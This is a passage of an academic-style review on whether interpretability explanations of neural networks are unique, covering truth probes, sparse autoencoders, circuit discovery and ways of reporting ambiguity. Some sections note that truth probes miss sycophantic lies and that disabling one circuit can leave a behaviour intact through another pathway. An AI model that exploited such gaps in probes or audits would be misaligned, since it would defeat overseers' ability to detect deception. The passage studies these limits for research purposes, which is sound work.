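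*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports on probes trained on simple factual statements without the word "not". From layer 4 onwards, the probes classified such statements almost perfectly. But in layers 4 to 10, they classified negated statements almost exactly backwards, with an AUROC of about 0. In the middle layers, they transferred well to negated statements.

One possible reason is that the early layers represent whether the words in a statement are associated. "Paris" and "France" are, so "Paris is in France" is true and "Paris is not in France" is false. A probe for this association would classify every affirmative statement correctly and every negated one incorrectly. If the early layers encode association and negation separately, no linear probe on them can classify both kinds of statement correctly, because truth is the XOR of the two, which no linear classifier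 can compute. The solution would then be to probe a later layer rather than to choose a different linear probe.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives clearer evidence that training data can produce the wrong probe. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from their training domain, so they were not badly overfitted. Probes trained on any of five types of truth also transferred well to the other four. But they failed to detect sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, and lies in a setting that reverses the usual expectations. A probe trained on the reversed setting had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the five types.

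A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, so at least one direction works for every tested domain. Probes trained on narrower datasets learned other directions that worked equally well on those datasets. The shared direction doesn't show that the model has one general representation of truth, because a linear probe can add up several directions that each work in one domain. A stronger test would leave one domain out of the training and check whether the probe works there.

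Further training of a model can also change how well a probe transfers. The direction for sycophancy was much closer to the direction for the five types of truth in base models than in chat models, which have been trained further to hold conversations. A probe that worked well on a base model could therefore fail to detect sycophantic lies in the chat version.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes trained only on contexts in which the model complies with its instructions. The truth and the answer that the instructions prescribe then fit the training data equally well, and validation on similar examples cannot distinguish them. Such a probe may fail in other contexts even though another linear probe could still read the truth from the same activations. The paper recommends testing on cases where the truth and the prescribed answer differ, with controls that show whether a failure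 comes from the probe or from a change in the activations.

### SAE features under distribution shift

If SAE features correspond to the concepts that a model uses, probes built from them might transfer better to new data than ordinary probes. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested this on Gemma-2-9B in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a study of 113 classification tasks. For eight of the tasks, they changed the test data, for instance by translating it or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. On the changed data, SAE probes generally did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the model's activations.

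One task was to detect the phrase "living room". The best SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to the English version and not at all to the French one. A feature for the English phrase and a feature for the concept would work equally well on English text, so the researchers could not tell from English data alone which one they had found.

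Kantamneni and colleagues also tested whether the SAE probes transferred poorly because they relied partly on features with only an accidental link to the task. They took three tasks with poor transfer and asked a language model to rank each probe's eight features by relevance. For two of the tasks, keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC on changed data by 0.024 and 0.052. The paper's account of the third task is inconsistent. These gains were much smaller than the loss from changing the data, so accidental features were not the main problem.

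Joshi and colleagues attribute such failures to a lack of identification, meaning that the training data did not determine which features should generalise. This fits the "living room" feature, but it doesn't explain why SAE probes did worse than logistic regression, which was trained on the same ambiguous data. The difference must come partly from which solutions each method tends to find. SAE probes also did slightly worse on unchanged data, so distribution shift doesn't explain the whole gap.

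*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) examined whether Gemma 2 represents that a question is answerable, and its results were more mixed. The researchers used 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, to select single SAE features. On new SQuAD questions, the best features were about 80 per cent accurate and linear probes about 90 per cent. At layer 31, several features and the linear probe transferred well to equations with or without an unknown variable. A few features did fairly well on questions about the ages of celebrities, but the linear probe did badly. None of the leading features did well on a set of yes–no questions.

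At layer 20, the SAE contained good features for the yes–no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but the search on SQuAD had not selected them. These features may each work in only one domain, in which case a better search would not find a general feature for answerability. Combining features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature in the other domains.

The linear probes were also very similar across random seeds, but their performance on new data varied greatly between datasets. Stable results in the original domain are therefore not evidence that a probe will work on new data.

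### Association, intervention and counterfactual

Joshi and colleagues argue that interpretability findings often fail to generalise because researchers claim more than their evidence supports. They use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which each level needs stronger evidence than the one before:

- Association: does A vary with B? Recorded activations and outputs are enough.
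- Intervention: does changing A change B, on average? The researcher has to make the change.
- Counterfactual: for this particular input, would changing A have changed B? The researcher also has to specify what stays fixed.

They apply these levels to common methods and compare the usual claims with what the evidence supports:

| Method | Common claim | What the evidence supports | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
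| Probe | The model computes with this concept | The concept is readable from the activations | Association |
| SAE | These features are the model's concepts | A sparse dictionary reconstructs the activations | Association |
| Automatic feature description | The feature stands for this concept | The description predicts when the feature is active | Association |
| Activation patching | These components are the mechanism | Changing them shifts the output on the tested prompts | Intervention |
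| Steering | The model represents the concept along this vector | Adding the vector changes behaviour | Intervention |

To find out how common such gaps are, Joshi and colleagues took 186 claims from 50 papers and compared the level of evidence each method provides with the level the wording suggests. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence, but this depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which some researchers use loosely. They blame unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings, and they do not estimate how many of the claims are false.

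Moving up the hierarchy does not by itself make a result transfer to new data. Suppose that a patch changes the output by 0.8 on short prompts and 0.2 on long ones. If 90 per cent of the tested prompts are short, the average effect is 0.74. If 10 per cent of the new prompts are short, it is 0.26. Both averages are correct interventional results. A researcher could predict the second average from the first experiment by reweighting the two groups, if the effect within each group stays the same. The theory of transportability, which Joshi and colleagues recommend, studies when such calculations are valid. Reweighting can't predict the effect on a new kind of jailbreak, because the old data contain no examples of it.

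The levels apply to a published claim from the bracket study. Li and colleagues report that one kind of hierarchical head, which they call sign-matching, suppresses the nesting rule even though networks that contain it tend to follow the rule. A sign-matching head attends to violations if the string ends with more closing than opening brackets, and to the other positions otherwise. The data support the link between having the head and following the rule, which is an association across networks.

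"Suppresses" is a claim about what happens under intervention. When the researchers made the attention of all heads uniform, networks with sign-matching heads became better at rejecting improperly nested strings. Doing this to one head at a time had a weaker effect in the same direction. This supports the claim for those interventions, but uniform attention might itself help the network, since earlier work showed that a transformer can check nesting with it. Replacing each head's attention with its average pattern gave the same result, but that pattern is also the same for every string, so this control doesn't fully rule out the alternative.

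The counterfactual claim is that a network would have rejected a particular string if the head had not been active. An average improvement does not establish this for every string, because performance on some may have worsened. Rerunning the network on the string with the head's attention flattened would show whether the claim is true.

The claim also depends on which data the researchers use to identify the heads. It holds for heads that show the sign-matching pattern on the new strings. But when Li and colleagues classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to lower accuracy on the new ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured violations on the new strings, so the heads classified as sign-matching differ between the two datasets.

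## Making questions answerable, and whether a unique answer is needed

When several explanations fit equally well, researchers can ask a question that distinguishes between them, train networks that allow fewer explanations, or report all the explanations that fit. They disagree about whether a unique answer is worth the effort of finding one.

### Richer queries

Interventions can distinguish explanations that ordinary inputs cannot, as setting one copy of the input to 1 did in the two-pathway network. According to Méloux and colleagues, a query distribution that covers many interventions can distinguish more explanations, but estimating each explanation's error then takes more data.

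For example, suppose two circuits have different errors on only one query in 1,000, and the difference on that query is 0.5. Their expected errors then differ by 0.0005. A researcher who draws queries at random needs about 3,000 of them for a 95 per cent chance of drawing that query at least once.

Running the decisive query deliberately takes less work, but someone has to find it first. Méloux and colleagues suggest a catalogue of interpretability tasks that would list, for each set of admissible explanations, which ones fit standard queries equally well, the smallest set of extra queries that leaves only one, and how much work those queries take to run. In the two-pathway network, three circuits tie, and two interventions on A separate them. In a large network, even listing the ties would be hard.

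### Fewer admissible explanations

Researchers can also narrow E, the set of admissible explanations, for instance by allowing only linear alignment maps. If E is too narrow, even its best member will have a large error. Researchers also can't find explanations outside E. For example, Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* that a search starting from specified algorithms cannot discover a circuit for an algorithm that nobody specified. Méloux and colleagues note in their study of small networks that researchers have no systematic way to choose which algorithms to test.

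People's limited capacity to follow an explanation is another reason to narrow E, in this case to small explanations. Studies suggest people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components, so a circuit with 900 edges may be correct without helping anyone understand the network. This limit isn't evidence that a small explanation exists, however.

### Simplicity and other explanatory virtues

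A researcher can rank the explanations that fit instead of excluding some of them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) starts from a case in which two groups published apparently valid but inconsistent explanations of the same model. Scientists in other fields also choose between theories that fit the same data, partly by "explanatory virtues" such as simplicity. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that these virtues are signs of truth, so preferring explanations that have them is more than a matter of taste.

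They distinguish three measures of simplicity: the number of entities an explanation posits, its description length in bits, and the length of the shortest program that could generate it. These measures can disagree. Suppose that a layer represents ten colours and ten shapes, and every input has one of each. We can compare two SAE dictionaries:

| | Separate attributes | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
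| Directions in the dictionary | 20 | 100 |
| Active features per input | 2 | 1 |
| Bits to specify an input | log₂ 10 + log₂ 10 ≈ 6.6 | log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 |

Sparsity favours the combinations. Description length favours the separate attributes, because both dictionaries need the same number of bits per input but the one with 20 directions takes less space to write down. (This assumes that all 100 combinations are equally common.)

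Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that replacing sparsity with description length in SAEs avoided unwanted feature splitting, gave a principled way to choose the dictionary's size, and made the explanation unique. Under the simple measure used here, however, uniqueness depends on the data. With two colours and two shapes, both dictionaries have four directions and need two bits per input, so they tie.

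Another virtue is being hard to vary, which means that no small edit improves the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as a local maximum of

log(accuracy of E) − k(E)

where E is here a single explanation, its accuracy is the probability it gives to the observed data, and k measures its complexity. In the two-pathway network, circuit {A} meets this condition on ordinary inputs. Removing A lowers the accuracy, and adding B makes the circuit more complex without improving it. Circuit {B} meets the condition too, and no preference that treats A and B alike can choose between them.

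Preferring unified explanations means choosing those whose parts also explain other behaviours. Induction heads, for example, seem to contribute to many tasks. If another behaviour depended on A, we would choose {A} over {B}, but that explanation would be incomplete because B also produces the original behaviour.

Selecting for sparsity still left more than one explanation in the small networks that Méloux and colleagues searched exhaustively. They also ask whether one extra node is a good enough reason to dismiss an entirely different explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge that explanatory virtues can conflict and that the right measure of simplicity for interpretability is an open question.

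They consider compact proofs a promising way to apply several virtues at once. In this method, a program takes the network's weights and an explanation, and proves a lower bound on the network's accuracy. A good explanation should give a tight bound from a short computation. For example, a model that reads three symbols from an alphabet of 64 has 64³ = 262,144 possible inputs. Running all of them gives the exact accuracy but no insight into how the model works. If an explanation shows that the model compares the symbols in pairs, the proof may have to check only 3 × 64² = 12,288 pairs. The proof must also assume the worst case for any part of the network left unexplained, which loosens the bound. Nobody yet knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models.

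### Coarser explanations

If several explanations differ only in detail, a researcher can describe the network at a level where they agree, for instance by reporting a subspace instead of its axes, or "a copy of the input" instead of A or B. But coarser descriptions lose information. The coarsest description of the two-pathway network, that it outputs X, is unique but doesn't explain how the network works. To avoid omitting too much, Méloux and colleagues recommend requiring that an abstraction account for all of the network's states and that researchers justify any omission causally. Circuit {A} would fail this requirement because setting B to 1 changes the output.

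Someone also has to decide which differences between explanations don't matter. Barbiero and colleagues propose defining interpretability by the transformations that should leave an explanation's meaning unchanged. Joshi and colleagues warn that choosing these transformations for human convenience could hide structure that affects the model's behaviour.

### Training networks that allow fewer explanations

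The remedies so far do not change the network itself. Ordinary training rewards correct outputs but leaves the internals largely unconstrained. Srinivas recommends training for smoothness to make gradients less arbitrary, and suggests that similar constraints, or a suitable architecture, might also make features less arbitrary. He leaves open which ones would work.

The choice of penalty matters because some common penalties favour redundancy. Suppose a network has to output X and has two copies of it, A and B, which it combines as w₁A + w₂B with w₁ + w₂ = 1. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is smallest when both are 0.5, so it spreads the computation over both copies. An L1 penalty is the same for every split in which neither weight is negative. A penalty on the number of non-zero weights favours using a single copy, which would leave only one pathway to find.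 Networks trained with different random seeds might still use different copies, but each network would have a unique answer.

Brain-inspired modular training encourages a network to place neurons with related functions close together. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) reports that this training made automated circuit discovery more efficient and improved the results. However, better circuits are not necessarily unique, and retraining large models takes a lot of compute.

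### Reporting a set of explanations

If the ties remain, Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting the whole equivalence class. For the two-pathway network, a researcher could report in one sentence that either pathway is enough and the data are consistent with both.

With finite data, the researcher can report a confidence set, which contains every explanation that might be among the best. Suppose that the tests estimate every candidate's error to within ε. Let e* be one of the best explanations and ê the one with the lowest measured error. Then

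measured error of e* ≤ L(e*) + ε ≤ L(ê) + ε ≤ measured error of ê + 2ε

A set that contains every candidate within 2ε of the lowest measured error therefore contains all the best explanations. By the earlier calculation, 3,501 tests are enough to give ε = 0.05 for a million candidates at once with 95 per cent confidence. The set would then contain every candidate within 0.1 of the lowest measured error.

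Nobody can list all the circuits in a language model, so researchers can report only those their searches find, perhaps with the edges these circuits share. The true set may be much larger.

### A Bayesian update

Méloux and colleagues also suggest a Bayesian approach, which assigns each explanation a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule:

P(explanation | data) ∝ P(data | explanation) × P(explanation)

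Suppose a researcher considers only circuits {A} and {B} in the two-pathway network and gives each a probability of 0.5. Because circuits are usually approximate, the researcher expects the right one to predict the output correctly 95 per cent of the time. On ordinary inputs, both circuits always predict the output correctly. Each such observation multiplies both probabilities by 0.95, and this factor cancels when they are rescaled to sum to 1. After 1,000 of these observations, each circuit still has a probability of 0.5.

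The researcher now sets A to 1 on an input with X = 0. Circuit {A} predicts an output of 1 and circuit {B} predicts 0. The network outputs 1, so

P({A} | output is 1) = (0.95 × 0.5) / (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) = 0.95

One intervention has shifted the probabilities, which 1,000 ordinary observations could not do, but the researcher is now 95 per cent confident in an incomplete explanation. A second intervention, setting B to 1, would favour {B} by the same factor and return both probabilities to 0.5, although each circuit would then have failed a test.

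The calculation can't assign {A, B} a high probability unless the researcher includes it as a candidate. If {A, B} starts with a probability of 0.1 and the other two circuits with 0.45 each, its probability rises to 0.17 after the first intervention and 0.68 after the second. The other two end at 0.16 each.

The prior also has to account for near-duplicates. If every circuit gets the same prior probability, a mechanism with 1,024 variants that differ only in unneeded connections starts with a probability of 99.9 per cent when the only alternative is a mechanism with a single version. Researchers should group the variants before assigning prior probabilities.

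Another difficulty is that a network is deterministic, so an approximate circuit's errors are systematic. Repeating an intervention on the same input adds no evidence, but a researcher who treated each run as independent would wrongly multiply the odds by 19 each time.

The same probabilities can help to choose the next intervention. The most useful intervention is typically the one whose result the likely explanations disagree about most. A query with a yes–no answer can at best halve the number of candidates, so it would take at least 16 queries to reduce the 45,543 interpretations of the XOR network to one. If some interpretations predicted the same answer to every query, no number of queries could distinguish them.

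### Reporting a circuit claim

Méloux and colleagues propose a series of reporting steps. We can apply them to the circuit with 1,158 edges that *All Circuits Lead to Rome* describes for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 Small:

| Step | What to report for this circuit |
|---|---|
| Declare the task | The queries ask which of two names the model prefers when every edge outside the circuit is zero. The admissible explanations are subgraphs, and the error is the share of wrong choices. |
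| Report the residual error | The error is zero on the tested prompts. |
| Analyse identifiability | The circuit is not unique. Another, with 1,289 edges, also has zero error and shares only 96 edges with it. |
| Quantify uncertainty | Circuits vary between searches. In a series of 20 with a penalty on overlap, only 11 edges appeared every time. |
| Test against null models | The same search should be run on copies of GPT-2 with random weights. The main experiments do not include this control. |
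| State the scope | The circuit can choose the right name alone under zero ablation. This does not establish that the full model normally uses it. |

Méloux and colleagues want researchers to report these things but don't insist on the formal notation. The third step is the hardest to complete, because failing to find a second circuit doesn't show that the first is unique.

They argue that the steps need not take much computation. Post-hoc methods require no retraining, some null models take at most one run of the network, and researchers can resample stored activations. This argument is convincing for probes, but circuits require more computation, because comparing a circuit with 20 random networks means repeating the search 20 times.

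### Whether a network runs one algorithm

A realist holds that a network runs one particular algorithm, which researchers can discover. There is more reason for optimism here than in most sciences, because a network's weights are fixed and anyone who has them can inspect every step of its computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that networks contain implicit explanations that people can extract and understand. A realist can therefore say that different explanations fit equally well only because the tests were too weak, as in the two-pathway network, where interventions revealed both pathways.

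Méloux and colleagues reply that their argument is compatible with realism. If there is one true algorithm, researchers still need evidence that singles it out, so identifiability matters most to realists.

There may also be no evidence that would single out one description. Méloux and colleagues compare the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Similarly, one neuron in their XOR networks is a NAND gate or a NOR gate depending on the cut-off used to divide its activations into 0 and 1. The researcher chooses that cut-off, so the activations alone don't determine which gate the neuron is. Realism is more convincing about which pathways a network contains than about which gate a neuron is.

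### Whether prediction and control are enough

Pragmatists judge an explanation by what people can do with it. Méloux and colleagues accept that uniqueness may not be essential if an explanation predicts behaviour, allows control or helps people to make decisions. They use this view to interpret the dispute over subspace patching, in which Makelov and colleagues and Wu and colleagues wanted different things from an explanation. One of Wu and colleagues' replies was that explanations found by such patching still allow prediction and manipulation.

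Pragmatists can point to practical successes. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which concepts extracted from a network improved the play of chess grandmasters, and work in which steering vectors induced refusal. They also discuss a 2025 proposal by Nanda and colleagues that researchers should measure progress with proxy tasks, chosen so that success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal. This avoids relying on scores such as reconstruction error, which are weak evidence of what a model has learned.

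Joshi and colleagues object that success on a proxy is informative only if it rules out explanations that would succeed on the proxy but fail at the ultimate goal. For instance, researchers have edited a fact in a model and found that the change disappeared when they rephrased the question. Méloux and colleagues add that a score that looks useful still needs a null model and an estimate of uncertainty.

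These objections don't show that an explanation has to be unique. If every explanation that passes the proxy test also works for the ultimate goal, it doesn't matter which one the researcher has. Pragmatists can check this directly when the goal is easy to test, but not when it concerns rare or unforeseen situations.

### Explanations as descriptive statistics

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, argue that an explanation summarises a complicated function, much as a mean summarises a dataset. The mean and the median of people's incomes are both well defined but answer different questions, so neither is the one true description. On this view, researchers should stop asking whether something is an explanation and ask which specific questions it can answer.

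A statistic has an interpretation, in their sense, if it clearly corresponds to some intuitive concept. One way to argue for this is to show that independent formalisations of the concept agree. For example, several definitions of computability from the 1930s turned out to be equivalent. Feature attribution methods are all supposed to measure which inputs are important, but they often disagree, so they cannot all be measuring the same thing. A counterfactual explanation does have an interpretation, because it shows what change to an input would have changed the prediction.

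Méloux and colleagues find this compatible with their framework for observational queries, but reply that claims such as "this component implements this step" also require causal analysis. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because the effect of patching a component is also a number computed from the network, and Bordt and colleagues allow a statistic to depend on the network's parameters as well as the function it computes. Their approach makes the measurement unique but leaves open whether a high patching effect shows where a mechanism is.

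### Better methods

Others may expect these problems to disappear as methods improve. Many of the failures came from particular techniques, and researchers have already fixed some of them. *Certified Circuits* offers guarantees that a discovered circuit remains stable when the examples of a concept change, much like the stability statisticians expect from a good estimator. It contrasts this with work by Hadad and colleagues, who use formal verification to certify that a given circuit stays faithful under small changes to the input.

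Méloux and colleagues reply that many such fixes, including random baselines and limits on a probe's capacity, are statistical remedies that researchers introduced case by case. Recognising them as statistical remedies would help researchers apply them consistently and see which problems remain. In particular, neither kind of guarantee rules out a second circuit with the same certificate.

A method can also require an explanation to hold at several levels of description and pass several kinds of test. Méloux and colleagues point to a framework of this kind from Vilas and colleagues, which was inspired by cognitive neuroscience. Like richer queries, these requirements can leave fewer possible explanations, but they don't guarantee that only one is left.

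### Uses that do and do not require a unique answer

Different uses can tolerate different amounts of ambiguity. Joshi and colleagues suggest how much a researcher needs to identify for three of them:

| Use | What the researcher needs to identify |
|---|---|
| Classifying activations into two groups | The representation up to an affine change of coordinates, which preserves linear separability |
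| Steering | The subspace for the concept, but not the axes within it |
| Editing a piece of knowledge | The individual variables |

Having several equally good answers is harmless when any of them would serve the purpose. If ten steering vectors each make a model's replies more formal without side effects, an engineer can use any of them.

Non-uniqueness is a problem when someone wants to remove a mechanism or certify that it is absent. One working circuit is enough to show that a model can do something, but an auditor has to rule out every pathway to show that the model has no mechanism for doing it. In the two-pathway network, a safety team that found and disabled circuit {A} would leave the behaviour intact, because B would still produce it.

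A valid compact proof guarantees a bound on how a model performs over a set of inputs, whether or not the explanation behind the proof is unique. Where such proofs are feasible, they could support some safety claims, such as that a behaviour is absent, without identifying the mechanism responsible.

### The difficulty of finding the best circuit

Even when a question has a unique answer, finding it may take too much computation. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham study this problem in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (ICLR 2025). Méloux and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that enumerating all the circuits in a complex model is intractable and that mechanistic interpretability may have fundamental limits.

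A small example shows how a search can miss a unique answer. A network outputs 1 if any of its five internal nodes is on, and it should output 1 for four inputs:

| Node | Inputs that turn it on |
|---|---|
| P | 1 and 2 |
| Q | 3 and 4 |
| R | 1 and 3 |
| S | 2 |
| T | 4 |

If ablated nodes are set to 0, {P, Q} is the only two-node circuit that works for all four inputs, and no single node does. A greedy search that removes unneeded nodes might remove P first, because R and S still cover inputs 1 and 2. It then removes Q, because R and T cover inputs 3 and 4. It stops at {R, S, T}, because it can't remove any more nodes.

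With five nodes, a researcher can check all 32 subsets. In general, finding the smallest circuit in such a network is the set-cover problem, and no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in the number of nodes and inputs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that circuit searches typically find only approximately optimal circuits. More interventions can make the best circuit unique, but they don't guarantee that a search will find it.
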